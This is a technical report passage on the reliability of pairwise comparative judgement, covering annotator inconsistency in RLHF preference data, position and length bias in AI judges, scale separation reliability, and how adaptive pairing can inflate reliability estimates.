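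Repeating the question with the responses in the same order doesn't help either. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the model Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of all the judges (a test–retest reliability of 0.992) but also one of the strongest position biases. A panel of different AI judges isn't a dependable solution. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not reliably make verdicts more accurate, because the models tended to make the same errors.

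### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no view of which response is better, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that their answers can look almost random when they are asked again months later. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Both seem likely when an annotator has to choose between two responses of almost equal quality.

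Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations out of 100, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same exchange twice, at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers help. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

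The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings and classified them using their own judgment, so these shares don't describe preference data in general. Scores are also harder to keep consistent than comparisons. A person who feels generous one day and strict the next will give the same response different scores, but may still prefer it to the same alternative.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is, suggests that inconsistency isn't just noise. Between two wordings of the same request, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of this could come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.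 Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models.

### When averaging helps

Averaging works well when some judges are careless. If 30% of judges choose at random and the rest see a gap of 1 logit, the better item wins 66% of the time instead of 73%. The estimated gap shrinks to 0.67 logits, but the order stays the same, and adding more judges will confirm it.

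People without a preference do the same limited harm if they choose at random. They do more harm if they instead pick the longer or the first response, because their answers then add a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving such answers less weight or leaving them out. Finding them requires repeat judgements, since a single choice looks the same whether or not the person had a preference.

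Legitimate disagreement needs different treatment. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a short one, each by 2 logits. The detailed answer wins 58% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it 0.3 logits ahead, as if everyone were nearly indifferent. But a chatbot trained to always give the detailed answer would give 40% of its users the answer they like less, and the average doesn't show how strongly they prefer the other one. A developer who wants to serve both groups has to record which annotator made each choice, or find out when people want detail.

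Annotators may also disagree because they read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each may answer consistently, so having the same person judge again won't expose the problem. If the developer had one meaning in mind, the remedy is to state it in the question.

Organisers of comparative essay grading sometimes drop judges whose choices fit the statistical model poorly. Researchers at Loughborough University discuss an objection by Kelly and colleagues, who see a conflict between relying on expert judgement and removing experts whose idea of good work differs. Dropping judges can also make a shared bias worse. If most judges are influenced by handwriting, a judge who ignores it will disagree with them and may be dropped. In Chambers and Cunningham's experiment, none of the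 ten examiners disagreed with the others enough to cause concern, even though as a group they judged scripts more harshly for blank answers than for wrong ones, which also earned no marks.

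## Measure whether the resulting ranking is reliable

Comparative judgement software produces a ranking even when the essays don't differ in quality. Suppose 100 essays are equally good and each is compared 20 times. Judges can only guess, so by luck some essays will win 15 times and others only five. The fitted scores will run from about −1.1 to 1.1 logits, and the Bradley–Terry model will give the top essay a 90% chance of beating the bottom one. Exam researchers therefore report the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that reflects true differences rather than error, and is zero for these essays.

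### Two ways to estimate reliability

Nobody knows the true scores of real essays, so researchers have to estimate reliability from the comparisons. The usual estimate is scale separation reliability (SSR), which Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give as

$$SSR = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. Errors make the estimated scores more spread out than the true ones, so subtracting $MSE$ leaves an estimate of the true variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each has a standard error of 0.75, the SSR is 0.91. An SSR of 0.5 means true differences and errors contribute equally to the spread. The true standard deviation is twice the typical error at 0.8 and three times the typical error at 0.9.

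Split-half reliability relies less on the model's standard errors. The organiser randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits the Bradley–Terry model to each group's decisions, and correlates the two sets of scores. After repeating this 100 or 1,000 times with different random splits, the organiser reports the average or median correlation. Each group supplies only half of the comparisons, so the result underestimates the reliability of the full ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by turning a correlation of $\rho$ into

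$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Across 101 datasets, Kinnear and colleagues found a median SSR of 0.91 and a median split-half reliability of 0.79. The correction raises 0.79 to 0.88, which removes most of the difference. But the formula was designed for tests made up of separate questions, so the corrected figure is approximate.

SSR is calculated from a single model fitted to all the judges' decisions, and it is trustworthy only if that model describes the judges well. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend SSR only when judges share one underlying view of quality, the true variance of the scores is at least 1, and the software does not pair items adaptively, because adaptive pairing can inflate SSR. Split-half reliability exposes some disagreements that SSR misses, but each half needs enough judges to represent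 the whole group. The lowest split-half figure Kinnear and colleagues found was 0.26, in a study with nine novice judges, while the SSR for the same data was 0.76.

*Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) tested whether SSR predicts how well two groups of judges will agree. The researchers took 26 groups of judges who had assessed things like essays, CVs and mood boards. They split each group in half in every possible way, or in 1,000 ways if there were too many, and compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves. The two were similar on average, but for a single assessment they could plausibly differ by 0.25 to 0.3 in either direction. The researchers count a difference of up to 0.3 as small, which seems generous, since it would let an SSR of 0.8 stand for a correlation of 0.5.

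Neither estimate detects a bias that all the judges share. Suppose a set of responses are equally good, but half are long and half are short, and every judge favours the long ones by 0.8 logits, which is roughly the bias implied by the AI judges' choices in PRIMEAPE. The reliability would be about 0.4 with 20 comparisons per response and about 0.8 with 100. Two separate groups of judges would then produce similar rankings because both groups favour length.

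### The same judges with a narrower set of items

Reliability describes a set of items as well as the people who judge them. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\varepsilon^2$ is the average error variance, then reliability is roughly

$$R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

The table applies this to three large sets of randomly paired items whose scores follow a bell curve. The judges are equally consistent in all three sets, so a gap of 1 logit always gives the better item a 73% chance of winning.

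| True standard deviation (logits) | Error variance after 20 comparisons per item | Reliability | Comparisons per item for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 | about 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | about 1,600 |

The typical standard error of an item's score falls from 0.7 logits in the widest set to 0.45 in the narrowest, because close pairs carry the most Fisher information. But the differences between items shrink much faster than the errors do.

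An organiser could also raise the reliability by adding some bad responses. If 100 responses have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the organiser replaces ten of them with responses 4 logits worse, the reliability rises from about 0.5 to about 0.8. The order of the other 90 is no more certain, so a developer who mainly wants to choose among good responses should calculate reliability for the good ones alone.

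Reliability also depends on who the judges are. In the data of Verhavert and colleagues, human resources consultants ranked 42 CVs with an SSR of 0.88, using about 22 comparisons per CV. Two groups of psychology students ranked the same CVs with SSRs of 0.62 and 0.66, using 15 comparisons per CV. If only the number of comparisons had differed, the students should have reached about 0.83. Medical professors judging trainees' reflections on an internship reached 0.77 with 19 comparisons per item, while laypeople reached only 0.67 with 30.

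When judges are less consistent, the same items get closer scores, because a logit measures distance relative to how consistently judges choose. A small spread of fitted scores can therefore mean that the items are similar, that the judges can't see the differences, or that they disagree about what counts as better. The SSR does not distinguish these explanations.

### How many comparisons to collect

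Advice on how many comparisons to collect is confusing partly because researchers count them in two ways. Kinnear and colleagues support the rule of thumb of ten comparisons per item, which means each item takes part in 20, because every comparison involves two items. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41, but they count the comparisons each item takes part in, so their rule requires about twice as many comparisons, not four times as many.

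Kinnear and colleagues also summarise a follow-up to the study by Verhavert and colleagues. The follow-up covered 49 assessments and found that each item needs 10 to 14 comparisons for an SSR of 0.7, and 26 to 37 for an SSR of 0.9. Kinnear and colleagues recommend 20 comparisons per item and aim for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. To choose this threshold, they split the judges into two halves in each of 64 datasets that did not use adaptive pairing. In 32 of the 35 cases where one half had an SSR above 0.8, its scores correlated above 0.7 with the other half's.

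This advice is based on what usually happened in past studies, most of them in education. The number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR across those studies. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in comparisons per item corresponded to an SSR only 0.07 higher. Within one set of items, the same increase should raise an SSR of 0.85 to about 0.98. The most likely reason for the weak relationship across studies is that they also differed in how varied their items were and how well their judges agreed.

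Three of the datasets came from Luckett and colleagues, who asked laypeople to compare cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each had an SSR below 0.8, even though every item was compared more than 100 times. By the formula above, the true standard deviation was at most about 0.4 logits. The researchers note that consumers often disagree about food, and opposite tastes partly cancel out when a model fits one score per item. Preferences between chatbot responses may be more like these food preferences than like exam marking, especially when annotators want different things from a response.

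Crompvoets and colleagues instead wanted to know how many comparisons it takes before the SSR is close to the true reliability, whether that reliability is high or low. They simulated sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 items with true variances of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.59 and 3. The 1.59 came from a real set of 135 essays. They ran each combination 100 times and recalculated the SSR after every new comparison, until the items had averaged 200 comparisons each.

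A variance of zero means that all the items are equally good, like the essays at the start of this section. The SSR should then be zero, but it was often too high early on. With 30 items, the average SSR stayed too high until each item had about 25 comparisons. With 100 items, it settled close to zero after about 40 comparisons per item. With 20 items, it soon fell to about −0.2, which is possible because the estimated scores can happen to be less spread out than their standard errors imply. An organiser who stopped early could see a positive SSR for a ranking that contained only noise.

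The recommendation of 41 comparisons per item comes from the most demanding simulated case in which the items truly differed, with 20 items and a true variance of 0.5. After 41 comparisons per item, the lower end of the SSR's 95% interval was no more than 0.10 below the true reliability. A margin of 0.05 would take 72 comparisons per item, and a margin of 0.01 more than 200. A ranking can meet the recommendation and still be unreliable. With a true standard deviation of 0.1, reliability after 41 comparisons per item would be only about 0.09. The simulation also didn't include any variances between 0 and 0.5, the range that contains both of the narrower sets in the table.

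Twenty comparisons per item is a sensible starting point for ordinary school essays, but not for responses that a trained model has already made similar. A small pilot would give a better target than any of these rules. If a pilot with 20 comparisons per item gives an SSR of 0.5, reaching 0.8 will take about four times as many, because the ratio of true variance to error variance has to rise from 1 to 4. Kinnear and colleagues advise also reporting split-half reliability when judges may find the items hard to compare, as they would with such similar responses.

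### Essays closer in level

*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* tested comparative judgement on English essays by language learners of similar ability. The first of its two studies used 48 essays on one question, with an average length of about 570 words. Nearly all were between upper B1 and C1 on the European scale of language proficiency, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The second study used 50 essays on five questions, with an average length of about 610 words. Their range was slightly wider, with two essays at C2.

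Both studies ended with an SSR of 0.82. The first reached 0.8 after 25 comparisons per essay and the second after 20. Earlier studies reached higher SSRs with shorter essays from learners of more varied ability. Sims and colleagues reached about 0.90 after about 11 comparisons per essay, and Paquot and colleagues reached 0.95 after 20. An SSR of 0.8 after 20 to 25 comparisons implies, by the formula for $R$, a true standard deviation of about 1 logit, less than half the typical value in school assessments.

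The scores also matched conventional grading less closely. Their rank correlation with grades based on a written scale was about 0.67 in both studies, compared with more than 0.90 for Sims and colleagues. In the first study, essays graded upper B1 and B2 had almost the same average rank.

A narrower range of proficiency would produce all of these results, but so might longer essays, which could tire judges or make them less attentive. The researchers think the narrower range is the more likely cause, but acknowledge that they can't separate the two because they had no long essays from a wide range of learners. An earlier study by Şahin further complicates the comparison because it reached a reliability of only 0.72 after about 20 comparisons per text. The new studies show that a ranking can still be reliable when the range is somewhat narrower, but essays between upper B1 and C1 differ far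 more than a typical pair of responses from a late-stage policy.

In the first study, reliability rose by less than 0.01 between 27 and 29 comparisons per essay. The researchers concluded that it had levelled off, but two more comparisons per essay would be expected to add only about that much at that point. If the judges had remained equally consistent, doubling the number of comparisons would have raised the SSR to about 0.90.

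### Posterior separation reliability

In October 2026, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, proposed a similar measure for Bayesian rankings. Like Gray and colleagues' method, their Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model updates probability distributions after every comparison, but here each distribution, called a posterior, describes one item's score. If item $i$ has a posterior with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, posterior separation reliability (PSR) for $N$ items is

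$$PSR = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)}$$

The fraction divides the average uncertainty about an item by the spread of the items' estimated scores. PSR is 1 when no uncertainty remains and 0 when the uncertainty equals the spread. It is negative when the uncertainty is larger, and has no lower limit.

The usual thresholds for SSR don't apply to PSR, although the formulas look alike. A Bayesian model pulls uncertain scores towards the average, which reduces the spread in the denominator. In the simplest case, where scores and errors follow bell curves and the model has learned the true spread, PSR equals $2 - 1/R$, where $R$ is the reliability as defined above. Reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 then give PSRs of 0.89, 0.75, 0 and −18. An organiser should therefore expect a large negative PSR from a batch of nearly equal responses, and it isn't a sign that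 the software has failed.

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested PSR only on simulated judgements. In 50 runs with ten items and 100 comparisons each, the median PSR rose as the ranking became more accurate. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since any reasonable measure of precision should rise as comparisons accumulate. A more informative test would keep the number of comparisons fixed and check whether PSR still predicts accuracy when the items are closer together or the judges share a bias.

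The same researchers tested how many answers could be random before the ranking became inaccurate. When judges saw differences clearly, coin tosses could replace 40% of the answers and the ranking had no more than about 5% of pairs in the wrong order. When the judges' perceptions were much noisier, the ranking didn't reach that accuracy even with no coin tosses. Careless judging therefore does less damage when the differences between items are large compared with the noise.

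### When agreement falls because responses improve

Preference datasets rarely contain 20 judgements of each response, so developers tend to track how often annotators agree and how often the reward model predicts their choices. Like SSR, both figures depend on the spread of quality. For the same three sets as before, the next table shows how often two equally consistent annotators would agree on a random pair, and how often a perfect reward model, which gives every response its true score, would match one annotator's choice.

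| True standard deviation (logits) | Two annotators agree | Perfect reward model matches one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 53% |

Suppose training improves every response to a prompt, but the worst improve most, so that the average rises by 3 logits and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5. Agreement drops from 76% to 55%, and even a perfect reward model's accuracy drops by 20 percentage points. Someone who saw only these figures might retrain the annotators or rebuild the reward model, although neither had become worse. Because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, comparisons among the new responses can't reveal the improvement. It would show up if annotators compared new responses with old ones, since an average new response would beat an average old one about 95% of the time.

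Falling agreement alone isn't evidence that responses have improved. They can also become equally bad, and annotators can become careless or start to interpret the instructions differently. To check the annotators, a developer can mix in pairs from the earlier, more varied batch. If agreement on those pairs is still about 76%, the annotators are probably as consistent as before and the new responses are harder to separate. If agreement has fallen on those pairs too, the annotators or their instructions are at least part of the problem.

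A developer can also work out how accurate a reward model could possibly be. Let $A$ be the rate at which two randomly chosen annotators agree on a pair, averaged over all pairs. If their answers are independent and the reward model doesn't know who is judging, its accuracy at predicting one annotator's choice can't exceed

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The limit is 86% with 76% agreement and 66% with 55% agreement. These limits are slightly above the figures in the table because they hold for any mix of easy and hard pairs. A reward model that predicts 62% of choices therefore performs poorly on the widest set, but almost as well as possible on the set with a standard deviation of 0.5.

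## Choose pairs adaptively without inflating reliability

With random pairing, reaching an SSR of 0.9 takes 26 to 37 comparisons per essay. Verhavert and colleagues cite a claim that adaptive pairing reaches 0.94 or above after about 13. Some of that reduction is real, because judges no longer spend time on obvious pairs. But matching essays by their estimated scores also inflates the SSR, sometimes so much that a ranking produced by coin tosses looks reliable.

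### Pollitt's algorithm

Alastair Pollitt developed the best-known adaptive algorithm with researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, who needed a way to assess online portfolios of design and technology work. Whitehouse and Pollitt later used a version of it to rank their 564 geography essays:

1. In the first round, the software pairs essays at random.
2. In the second and third rounds, it pairs essays that have won equally often. These are called Swiss rounds, after a type of chess tournament that pairs players in the same way.
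3. From the fourth round on, it fits the Bradley–Terry model after every round and pairs essays with similar estimated scores.
4. Also from the fourth round, each judge's next pair keeps one essay from the last pair, so the judge has only one new essay to read.

Keeping an essay saves time, though a judge who misreads it may get two comparisons wrong instead of one.

Pollitt wanted pairs that were close in quality, but not as close as possible. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, explains that the portfolio project aimed for a gap of 0.67 logits, at which the better portfolio wins about twice as often as it loses. A comparison at that gap has 90% of the Fisher information of a perfectly matched one, and the judges found such portfolios different enough to tell apart. If the aim is only to find out which item is ahead,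 a comparison at a gap of 0.67 is about 40 times as informative as one at a gap of 0.1.

In the portfolio project, 28 judges compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs and reached a high reliability of 0.95. The geography essays reached 0.97, although each was compared only about 12 times. With so few comparisons, an SSR of 0.97 requires the estimated scores to have a standard deviation of at least 3 logits, while 2 to 2.5 is typical of school essays. The geography essays may have varied that much, or the method may have exaggerated the spread of their scores.

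### How luck stretches the scale

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive judging with random answers. The SSR could exceed 0.8 even though the true reliability was zero. The SSR can also overstate reliability when answers aren't random. De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022), in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*, cite another of Bramley's results, that a true reliability of 0.70 can produce an SSR of 0.95.

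For example, suppose four scripts, A, B, C and D, are equally good, so every judgement is a coin toss. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. The software then pairs the winners, A with C, and the losers, B with D. This time A and B win. A now has two wins, B and C have one each, and D has none.

By default, the program behind No More Marking's scores counts two wins out of two as 1.7 wins. The Bradley–Terry model then puts A 3.5 logits above D and gives A a 97% chance of beating D, although nobody has compared them. Any other result of the coin tosses would have produced the same spread, with different scripts at the top and bottom. If the software had instead paired each winner with the loser of the other pair, the spread would have averaged 2.0 logits, and a quarter of the time all the scripts would have tied.

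Comparing A with D would probably expose the mistake. The two are equally good, so D has an even chance of winning, and a single win for D would cut the estimated distance between them from 3.5 logits to 0.8. A win for A would raise it only to 3.7. But the software calculates Fisher information from the estimated scores, which imply that A is almost certain to win. The calculated information is less than an eighth of that for a perfectly matched pair, so an adaptive algorithm avoids this comparison.

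With only four scripts, the software soon runs out of other pairs and has to compare A with D, but with 564 essays it can keep pairing lucky essays with each other. If the geography judges had picked winners by tossing coins, about 70 essays would have won all three opening rounds, and the software would then have paired them mostly with other winners.

Verhavert and colleagues point out that adaptive pairing may reduce the scores' standard errors but also inflates the scores' spread by an unknown amount, so the SSR, which depends on both, no longer shows how reliable the scores are.

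Pollitt's algorithm was modelled on adaptive exams, which don't have this problem. An adaptive exam gives harder questions to students who are doing well. Hundreds of earlier students have answered those questions, so each question's difficulty is known and stays fixed. When a judge compares two essays, both scores are still estimates, and an error in one can spread to the other.

The bias matters less to someone who needs only the order of the essays than to someone who reports their scores, because stretching a scale evenly would leave the order unchanged. However, Hamilton and Tawn warn that the bias may affect the order too, and an inflated SSR may lead an organiser to stop before the order is settled.

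### A test with real essays

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) looked for the same inflation in real judgements. It used 150 scripts from an English exam for 16-year-olds, each a diary entry or blog post of about 500 words. One set of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs and a separate set judged random ones, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*.

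For a subset of the scripts, the researchers also collected comparisons of every script with every other. Early luck can't influence which pairs judges see when every pair is compared, so these results showed how far the adaptive scale had stretched. The adaptive study's reported reliability of 0.97 fell to 0.84 after correction, and the study with random pairs reached 0.72. (The earlier conference version gave 0.82 and 0.70.) If the standard errors were accurate, the fall from 0.97 to 0.84 means the adaptive scale was about 2.3 times too wide. The geography essays also had a reliability of 0.97, so the same stretching would put their true reliability near 0.84 too.

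Even the corrected 0.84 is higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have made the scores more precise. But different examiners judged the two sets of pairs, and some groups of examiners are more consistent than others. The researchers also compared both sets of scores with the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and for a different essay by the same candidates. The scores from random pairs matched these marks slightly better, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the adaptive scores were more valid.

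### Less adaptive pairing and better estimates

Pollitt answered Bramley in 2015 with his own simulations, which used the spread of scores in earlier adaptive studies as a realistic spread of true scores. This is circular, because the dispute is about whether adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread in those studies.

Kimbell, who worked on the Goldsmiths project, accepts that Bramley found a real problem. He reports that the company running the software solved it with a modified algorithm, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch presented in 2018. De Vrindt and colleagues explain that the modified algorithm chooses early pairs whose estimated scores are further apart. The software from Crompvoets and colleagues instead takes the script with the largest standard error and draws its opponent at random, favouring scripts with similar scores. This weighting is weaker when the standard error is larger,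 so early pairs are close to random and later ones are better matched.

Both changes make judges more likely to contradict a lucky early result, but they also reduce the efficiency that adaptive pairing was meant to provide. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn think this caution limits the method, and they would rather keep the adaptive pairs and correct the scores afterwards.

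They simulated sets of 100 scripts whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2 logits. Each script took part in 20 comparisons, with either random or Swiss pairing throughout. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of pairing method and score distribution, and tried four ways of pulling extreme scores towards the middle. All four substantially reduced bias with random pairs, but only the α-adjustment did so with Swiss pairs.

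The formulas help to explain the difference. No More Marking's default, the ε-adjustment, changes a script's number of wins by

$$\varepsilon\left(1 - 2\,\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{comparisons}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. Adaptive pairing gives strong scripts strong opponents, so even the best script may win only 12 times out of 20. The adjustment then takes off just 0.06 of a win, even if the script's score is far too high. The α-adjustment replaces the share of comparisons won with the script's average predicted chance of beating every other script in the set. If that average is 95%, the adjustment takes off 0.27 of a win, more than four times as much.

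The α-adjustment has the same effect as adding a fraction of a win for each script against every other script. For 100 scripts and an $\alpha$ of 0.3, the fraction is 0.003. These imaginary results include the top script losing to the bottom one, a kind of result that adaptive pairing rarely collects.

Hamilton and Tawn prefer to correct the bias with a bootstrap, which estimates it by simulation. A bootstrap generally treats the fitted scores as true, simulates new judgements from them and fits the model again. If the new scores are more spread out than the original ones, the original scores were probably too spread out too, and the software can shrink them accordingly. In the simulations, this removed most of the bias for all the score distributions and both kinds of pairing.

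However, the simulated judges all followed the Bradley–Terry model. A bootstrap based on that model can't correct a preference for length or neat handwriting. The scores in the simulations were also about as varied as those of ordinary school essays, so the results don't show how well either correction works on a set of near-ties.

### Reference scripts with fixed scores

Verhavert and colleagues remove the cause of the stretching by making comparative judgement more like an adaptive exam. Judges first compare a large set of scripts using roughly random pairs. The software fixes the scores of these scripts, which then serve as anchors, and places each new script as follows:

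1. It pairs the new script with a randomly chosen anchor of about average quality.
2. It estimates the new script's score from the result.
3. It picks the anchor whose score is closest to that estimate.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate is precise enough or the script reaches a maximum number of comparisons.

A new script that wins by luck still faces a better opponent next, but that opponent's score is fixed. If the script isn't that good, it will start losing to the anchors and its score will fall. The researchers tested the method with 140 anchors in a real assessment and 200 in a simulation. The method needed fewer comparisons than random pairing, was just as accurate and did not stretch the scale.

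If each anchor takes part in 20 comparisons, preparing a set of 140 requires 1,400 comparisons before anyone judges a new script. Each comparison with an anchor also helps place only one new script, whereas comparing two new scripts helps place both. The method is therefore most attractive when an organiser can reuse the anchors, for example when a school sets a similar task every year.

Step 3 also deliberately gives judges near-ties. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues note in *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* (2025) that such pairs take longer to judge, which offsets some of the saving. Choosing anchors about 0.67 logits away, as Pollitt did with portfolios, should make judging easier while losing only 10% of the information.

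The stopping rule needs care when the new items are close together. Verhavert and colleagues calculate the reliability of a single score as

$$SSR_i = \frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2 - SE_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is the standard deviation of the anchors' scores and $SE_i$ is the standard error of the new score. If the anchors have a standard deviation of 2 logits, ten well-matched comparisons bring this figure to 0.9. Now suppose that the new items are chatbot responses whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each response still gets a reliability of 0.9, but by the usual formula the ranking of the new responses has a reliability of about 0.02. The method has located the whole batch on the scale fairly well, and revealed almost nothing about the order within it.

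### Matching texts before anyone has judged them

Early results can distort the choice of pairs most because the software has little other information at that point. De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer added information from the texts themselves. Their software measures how similar the essays are, using embeddings and similar methods, and starts by pairing the most similar ones. As judgements come in, it gives less weight to text similarity and more to Fisher information. In simulations based on two sets of real essays, this reduced both the number of judgements needed and the inflation of the SSR.

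The method assumes that similar texts are of similar quality. That may be a reasonable first guess for school essays, since weak writers often make the same kinds of mistakes. It seems a poor basis for pairing a chatbot's responses, because the most similar ones would often be near-copies, and judges would spend the first rounds comparing them.

Predicting quality directly is more promising. De Vrindt and colleagues describe a later simulation in which a language model learned from essays judges had already scored, then predicted scores for essays on a new task. A Bayesian Bradley–Terry model started from these predictions and updated them after each judgement. The method reached a reliability of 0.70 with 15% to 41% fewer judgements.

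But part of that reliability comes from the predictions. If the language model overrates long essays, a short assessment may not include enough judgements to correct that bias. The risk is greater for near-ties, because even a small prediction error can be larger than the true gap.

### When to stop an adaptive session

Organisers often use the SSR to decide when they have enough judgements. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a post by RM Compare, which sells adaptive judging software, recommends watching the SSR during a session and adding rounds only if it is below the desired threshold. If adaptive pairing has inflated the SSR, the session will end too early. RM Compare says in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that its results are now "genuinely reliable", but an organiser can't verify that from the SSR.

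Even an unbiased SSR fluctuates by chance, so someone who stops as soon as it crosses a threshold is more likely to stop on a lucky high. It is safer to fix the number of comparisons in advance, or to stop according to the standard errors, which don't rise or fall with the spread of the scores. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) tested standard error limits of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*. If these are in logits, reaching 0.30 takes at least 44 comparisons per script, even with perfectly matched opponents. Near-ties would still be unsorted at that point, since a standard error of 0.30 is three times as large as a gap of 0.1 between two scripts.

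### How much matching can save

Adaptive pairing saves comparisons by avoiding pairs that differ widely in quality, so it can't save much when there are few such pairs. The table compares random pairs with perfectly matched ones, for large sets of items whose true scores follow a bell curve.

| True standard deviation (logits) | Fisher information in an average random pair | Most that perfect matching could add |
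|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | about 110% |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | about 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | about 0.5% |

For ordinary school essays, perfect matching would roughly double the information in each comparison. For a set with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, it would add at most 11%, and real software would gain less because it has only estimates of the true scores. In that set, pairing items 0.67 logits apart would be slightly less informative, on average, than pairing at random.

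The risk of inflation doesn't shrink in the same way. Judging near-ties is close to tossing coins, and Bramley and Wheadon got an SSR above 0.8 from coin tosses. Pairing nearly equal responses adaptively therefore offers little benefit and may produce a very misleading reliability figure. Random pairing is better unless the organiser wants something other than a precise score for every item.

### Rules that look further ahead

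Newer selection rules use more than the closeness of two scores. Jayasinghe and colleagues compared several of them in simulations with 5 to 25 items, using the Bayesian model for which they proposed PSR. Their entropy rule picks the pair whose order is most uncertain. Knowledge-gradient rules instead pick the pair whose comparison is expected to improve the ranking most. For every possible pair, the software calculates how much the ranking would improve if each item won, then averages the two improvements, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

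The researchers tried three definitions of improvement. One rule maximizes the expected change in the order, another the fall in uncertainty about each item's rank, and a third, KG-SSR, the rise in the measure they call PSR.

The entropy rule recovered the order best at low and moderate levels of noise, but KG-SSR did better at the highest level. The researchers suggest that the entropy rule wastes comparisons when judgements are unreliable, because it selects pairs whose uncertainty comes from noise. This seems plausible, and near-ties would make the problem worse. The order of two almost equal items stays uncertain after hundreds of comparisons, so the rule may keep selecting that pair.

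But at the highest noise level, the model still estimated each item's probability of having each rank better with the entropy rule. So the best rule depended on the purpose of the ranking as well as on the noise.

Even at the highest noise level in the simulations, an item one standard deviation better than another would still win about 86% of the time, if the spread the researchers report is a standard deviation. The true scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, similar to that of ordinary school essays. The simulations therefore don't show which rule is best for a set with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, let alone 0.1.

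KG-SSR also raises a problem like the one Bramley found. When software chooses pairs to raise a reliability measure, evaluators shouldn't use the same measure as evidence that it succeeded. Jayasinghe and colleagues' results supporting PSR come from a different selection rule, so they don't settle whether PSR remains trustworthy under KG-SSR.

The same study gives some support for mixing in random pairs. Its proof that the ranking eventually becomes correct requires the software to keep sampling every pair, but with 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule tried only 49% of the possible pairs. Picking a random pair 20% of the time raised coverage to 72%, and the final ranking was about as accurate or slightly less so.

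### Choosing a rule for the purpose

For a full ranking of varied essays, the entropy rule is a reasonable choice, as long as a fixed share of the pairs is random. The random pairs can also show whether the scale has stretched. Before each one, the software records the predicted chance that the higher-scored essay will win. If the estimated scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits, these predictions average 83%. If the higher-scored essays then win only 72% of the time, the true standard deviation is closer to 1. In a session with 1,000 comparisons, making one pair in five random gives 200 checks, enough to measure the win rate with a standard error of about three percentage points.

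If the items are close together, random pairing is better, but ranking them all will still take a very large number of comparisons.

Fixed anchors are a better choice for a grade boundary. The software can pair each doubtful script with anchors near the boundary and stop once the script is clearly on one side. Scripts far from the boundary need only a few comparisons. Anchors near the boundary should get extra comparisons when the organiser first sets their scores, because an error in those scores could affect every script close to the boundary.

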